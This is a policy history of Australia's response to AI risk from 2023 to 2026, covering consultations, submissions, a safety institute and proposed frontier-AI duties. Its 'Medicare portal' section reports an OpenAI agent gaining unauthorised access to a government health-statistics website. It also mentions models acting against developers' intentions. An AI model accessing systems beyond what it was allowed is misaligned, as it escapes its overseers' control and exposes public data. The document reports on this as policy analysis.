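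David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, called the response "a vanilla booklet which just kicks the can down the road" and complained, correctly, that it had no timetable. Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence who had contributed to several submissions, found it "a little light and a little late" in *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*. He thought the government had identified risks in areas such as policing but had taken few concrete steps to avoid them.

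But Walsh thought the biggest risk the government had failed to address was missing out on AI's benefits. He calculated that Britain, with an economy and population about three times as large as Australia's, had invested about 20 times as much in AI. On those figures, the gap is still more than sixfold after adjusting for size. His criticism could have led the government to spend more on AI but nothing on the charity's concerns.

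Niusha Shafiabady, an academic at Charles Sturt University, complained in Cyber Daily's *Industry responds to government's AI consultation interim response* (2024) that long-term threats were missing "altogether", but her examples were AI's effects on schooling and jobs. She also doubted that voluntary cooperation with large technology companies would protect anyone. Nobody quoted in Cyber Daily or iTnews objected that the government had said too little about catastrophe.

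Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, also had grounds for disappointment. Its submission asked for mandatory rules, an "unacceptable risk" category of banned uses, and exemplary damages for people harmed by government systems. The government reported that submitters had proposed bans, but did not include any in its actions. It also did not take up the proposal for damages, which was a narrow version of what Good Ancestors Policy wanted on access to justice.

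Good Ancestors later described the response only briefly, recalling that the government had called for further work on a risk-based approach. It thought the guardrails paper of September 2024 was much more mature than the original discussion paper. But it still considered the acknowledgement of AI risks unresolved in 2025, when it subtitled *Horizon 2*, its submission on the national cyber security strategy, "A Chance to Acknowledge and Address Artificial Intelligence Risks".

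### Whether the submission made a difference

After Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, one supporter of the campaign wrote online that they would like to think their community's work had affected the decision. They mentioned the experts' open letter, the 70 or so community submissions and the charity's own submission. Another supporter acknowledged that it was hard to know what would have happened without the campaign, but was sure it had made AI safety a more normal subject for senior decision-makers. Both were writing about the declaration, two months before the interim response.

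AGORA's copy of the response does not name Good Ancestors Policy. It names UNICEF, the industry group Insurtech Australia, Professor Rocky Scopelliti and a research centre on automated decision-making, whose submission the government used for a diagram of harms. The centre announced the citation two days after the response, in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024). The charity's absence is not very significant, because the department had received 510 submissions. The response does not name the Gradient Institute either, and that institute's chief executive joined the government's expert group the month after the response.

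The interim response leaves out the proposal for an Australian lab, which was among the charity's most distinctive ideas. The government did adopt some of its other ideas, such as concern about frontier models and a commitment to international work, but it could have got these from many other people. The government said it drew on its first reading of the submissions, the work of other parts of government, and international discussions such as those at the summit, but did not say how much each had contributed to its conclusions.

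The summit seems the more likely source of the acknowledgement of risks to humanity. In that passage, the government first promises to be consistent with the declaration, whose signatories had also written of "substantial risks" from frontier models. Australia would probably have signed without any domestic campaign, since Britain, the United States and China all did. Other governments had also acted on frontier models. In October 2023 the United States had begun requiring developers of powerful systems to share safety test results, and in December EU lawmakers had agreed on rules for general-purpose models. The Australian government discussed both in its response and wanted its own rules to work alongside those of other countries.

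The submissions are more likely to have influenced the passages about domestic regulation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation* reported that submitters had called for guardrails against "unforeseen risks from powerful 'frontier' models". Good Ancestors Policy's workshops had helped many members of the public write submissions, so they may have influenced officials more than its own submission did. But the Gradient Institute had made the same case in more technical detail, and the response gives no way to separate the two organisations' effects.

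In a later appeal for funds, Good Ancestors wrote that the government had used its briefs "to inform internal decision-making" and that it could not share all the evidence publicly. It did not link these claims to the 2023 consultation. It also reported that officials sometimes said they had heard "similar" ideas from other sources, which it attributed to its own public campaigning. Some of those ideas may have come from the campaigning, but officials could also have heard them from the Gradient Institute or at Bletchley Park.

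## From the interim response to a safety institute and a proposed regulator, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, four months after the interim response, Australia signed a second international declaration on AI at a summit in Seoul. In an August media release, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, Australians for AI Safety described the Seoul Declaration as a commitment to "create or expand" safety institutes, and complained that Husic had not said what Australia would do about it. The declaration was looser than that, because its signatories supported one another's efforts to set up safety institutes, research programs or other relevant bodies, so a country could meet that commitment without opening an institute. But the declaration did mention safety institutes and Australia had signed it, so the campaign could cite it, and Good Ancestors Policy was still doing so the following January.

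### The Senate inquiry

In March 2024 the Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI. Good Ancestors Policy sent the committee a much more definite version of the lab it had requested in 2023. According to the charity's own summary, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, its submission concentrated on how Australia could establish an AI safety institute. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research into the safety of frontier systems and work with similar bodies overseas. The proposal no longer included building models, which had been the most expensive part of the 2023 request, and this made it easier to compare with what other countries were doing.

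Sadler gave evidence at a hearing, as did Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a startup that tests frontier models for AI companies and governments. Pour, whose company stood to gain from more testing, told the senators that an institute would help create an export industry and that the outcome could be catastrophic if the government did nothing. Microsoft's Lee Hickin also saw value in Australia joining the network of institutes then forming, though an institute that only gives advice places little burden on a company like Microsoft.

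Independent senator David Pocock worried that Husic kept creating temporary advisory bodies and had taken no steps towards a permanent institute. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me", according to Australians for AI Safety.

The campaign had also changed its main argument. In 2023 it had mostly talked about the danger, but Sadler now argued that the government would miss its economic goals for AI unless it convinced Australians that it was working to make the technology safe. The release cited a University of Queensland survey in which 80% of Australians considered AI risk a global priority. Most respondents chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" when asked what the government should focus on. These answers help a politician judge whether an institute would be popular, but they do not show what people would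 give up for safety.

### The ten guardrails

On 5 September 2024 Husic and his department published a proposals paper on the mandatory guardrails that the government had promised in January to consider. The ten proposed guardrails would require an organisation to assign responsibility for compliance, manage risks, look after its data, test its systems and keep them under human control. It would also have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, let them challenge the results, share information with others in the supply chain, keep records, and have its compliance assessed. According to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, a notice from a manufacturing industry body, the paper also defined high-risk AI and set out three options for putting the guardrails into law. The options ranged from amending existing laws to passing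 a single AI act for the whole economy.

The department went much further on risk than it had in 2023, discussing the use of AI in weapons, the loss of human control over AI, and accidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Good Ancestors welcomed this and supported obligations for developers of frontier systems. But it objected to applying one set of guardrails to every model, developer and deployer, which it argued would produce "overregulation, underregulation, or both". It also complained that the consultation period was less than half as long as in 2023 and too short to coordinate a joint response from Australians for AI Safety.

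The charity's objection resembled the Gradient Institute's criticism of the original risk levels, and later events strengthened it. The department had put two sets of duties into one package. The first, on companies that use AI in hiring or lending, would have affected thousands of Australian businesses. The second, on frontier developers, would have affected a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign. Anyone who opposed the first set for economic reasons would also be holding up the second.

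The Senate committee also grouped general-purpose models with high-risk uses. Its final report, in November 2024, called for dedicated legislation covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, with a list of those uses that had to include general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Listing models was odd, since a model is not a use, but in effect it treated a large language model as a risk whatever its purpose, as the charity's second axis was meant to do.

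In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails and legislating specifically for AI only as "a last resort". According to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*, the commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade. That is a reason to be careful about burdening businesses that want to adopt AI, but it has less bearing on whether a developer in California should have to test a model for dangerous abilities.

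### An institute on a small budget

Good Ancestors had made its own economic case in January 2025, when its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* asked the Treasury for an institute costing between $8 million and $50 million a year. The submission said this was at most 0.1% of what AI could be worth to Australia, which it put at between $45 billion and $600 billion a year by 2030. The percentage is not very informative, because Australia would get most of that value with or without an institute.

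Its argument about trust was better. The charity said Australians were more worried about AI safety than people in any other country, that distrust was the main thing holding back adoption, and that fast adoption would be worth 156% more a year than slow adoption. The 156% matches the Tech Council's range for generative AI, from $45 billion to $115 billion a year. On those numbers, even a $50 million institute would pay for itself by closing less than a thousandth of the gap. But it is doubtful whether the institute would close any of the gap, because testing a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens may not do much to reassure someone who does not want software to decide their loan application.

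The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Husic had left the ministry by then, and Tim Ayres was the minister for industry and science. The institute was to evaluate new AI technologies, monitor emerging risks and harms alongside industry regulators, and give guidance to government, business and the public, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. Kate Conroy heads the institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has an advisory role.

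The government pledged a modest $29.9 million for the institute, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. The pledge reportedly covers four years, which makes it about $7.5 million a year, slightly below the range Good Ancestors had proposed. Canada had budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute, or roughly A$11 million a year. Singapore had given the job to an existing university research centre that it had set up with S$50 million. Britain had started with far more, £100 million, or around A$200 million.

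An institute of this size can employ perhaps a few dozen people. That may be enough to interpret other countries' test results and run some tests on models already on the market, but not to examine every new frontier model closely. Some supporters also expected it to do a regulator's work, which it could not do whatever its size. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions thought it would help hold technology companies accountable and ensure that they complied with Australian law.

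The National AI Plan followed on 2 December, and the ten guardrails did not go forward as legislation for the time being. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government promised protections that were "proportionate, targeted and responsive", with new laws "where needed". Existing law would apply, with amendments where officials found gaps, and companies would have voluntary guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a law firm's review, also describes a reliance on voluntary standards in place of a comprehensive AI act. The government had created the institute that the charity wanted about a week earlier, but it had now set aside rules that might have obliged companies to cooperate with it.

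The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April, more than 16 months after the final report. Its overview compared AI with electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that could reshape business and public services. The comparison suits a policy of regulating uses, but not a technology that can act without instructions.

### Two speeches in July 2026

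Charlton, the assistant minister, was talking about that sort of technology in his July 2026 speech. When Husic was asked about extinction in 2023, he had brought up Robodebt, but Charlton was concerned that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The charity had little evidence of that danger in 2023. By 2026, Charlton could describe models as already acting this way.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had other priorities that month. In a speech on 15 July he announced national AI standards that would set rules for data centres' energy use and require AI companies to compensate Australian creators. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. The government also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on the day of the speech, partly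 to help "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the department's *Office of AI*.

Five days later the government published a list of consumer safety priorities, including privacy, AI in the workplace and a duty of care for online services. The law firm Lander & Rogers concluded that regulation was back on the agenda "in a more targeted form" than the 2024 guardrails. The priorities mostly concerned present harms and economic interests. Parliament then created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*).

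### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with data on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It then apologised for the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report. The information the agent took has since become public. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and it is unclear whether anyone broke an Australian law.

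The breach did little damage, but it exposed a weakness in the government's approach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it should not. This suggests that the model was still in training in June. If so, nobody in Australia had deployed it, and a rule about high-risk uses would not have applied. The Gradient Institute had described this kind of danger in 2023 as development risk. An Australian institute that tested finished models would probably not have caught it either. A duty on OpenAI to report the breach quickly would have helped the government most directly, and Kwon said the company would support one.

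The committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. The second idea is more practical, because a company that wants Australian land and power for a data centre has a reason to bargain, whereas OpenAI has no obvious reason to admit Australian inspectors to its offices. The condition would not affect companies that train their models elsewhere.

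Pocock, who had pressed for an institute in 2024, was unhappy with how the committee produced this letter. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy beforehand, making several suggestions and writing "fine" beside some passages. The committee's Labor and Liberal co-chairs both insisted that it was working independently. The markings are a reason for caution in treating the letter as outside pressure on the government, though they do not prove that the office dictated anything.

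### The proposals of November 2026

On 10 November Albanese announced new duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them. The duties differ a good deal from the guardrails of two years earlier.

| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who they cover | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia |
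| Main duties | Ten, from risk management and record-keeping to human control | Secure models throughout development and deployment; manage serious risks; allow independent evaluation; report incidents rapidly; publish safety plans |
| Enforcement | Three legal options, with no decision between them | A new regulator with "significant penalties", amounts not yet set |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not legislated | Announced; legislation for the wider AI standards due in early 2027 |

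The government had in effect split the 2024 package in two and revived the half that concerned frontier developers. Companies would have to report hacks and misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The duties would cover models still in development and would apply regardless of how Australian customers used a model. EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so Albanese was generous in calling Australia a "first mover".

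The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, after OpenAI's disclosure. Some commit it only to consider an idea, such as criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another such idea, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit a crime if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

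This is the closest the government has come to meeting the charity's 2023 request on accountability. It addresses the case that had most troubled the charity, in which a model does something that no person decided it should do. But convicting a developer would not by itself compensate the person harmed. Courts would also have to decide which steps are reasonable even though, as the Gradient Institute had pointed out, testing cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

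Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the institute would do the independent testing of new models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The review also called for it to work more closely with the country's cyber agencies. The matter was urgent partly because, according to Burke, AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

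The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of those who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" An advisory body with about $7.5 million a year could choose which models to examine. Once the law requires every frontier company to allow an independent evaluation, the institute will need enough staff to carry them all out, or the government will have to accept evaluations by private firms and find a way to check their quality. The duty to allow testing would at least secure access to the models, which more funding could not do. Until now, an Australian institute has had to rely on companies' goodwill for that access.

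The joint committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, later in November. It supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that none of the recommendations was yet law. The duties Albanese had announced, and the regulator that was to enforce them, had not been legislated either.
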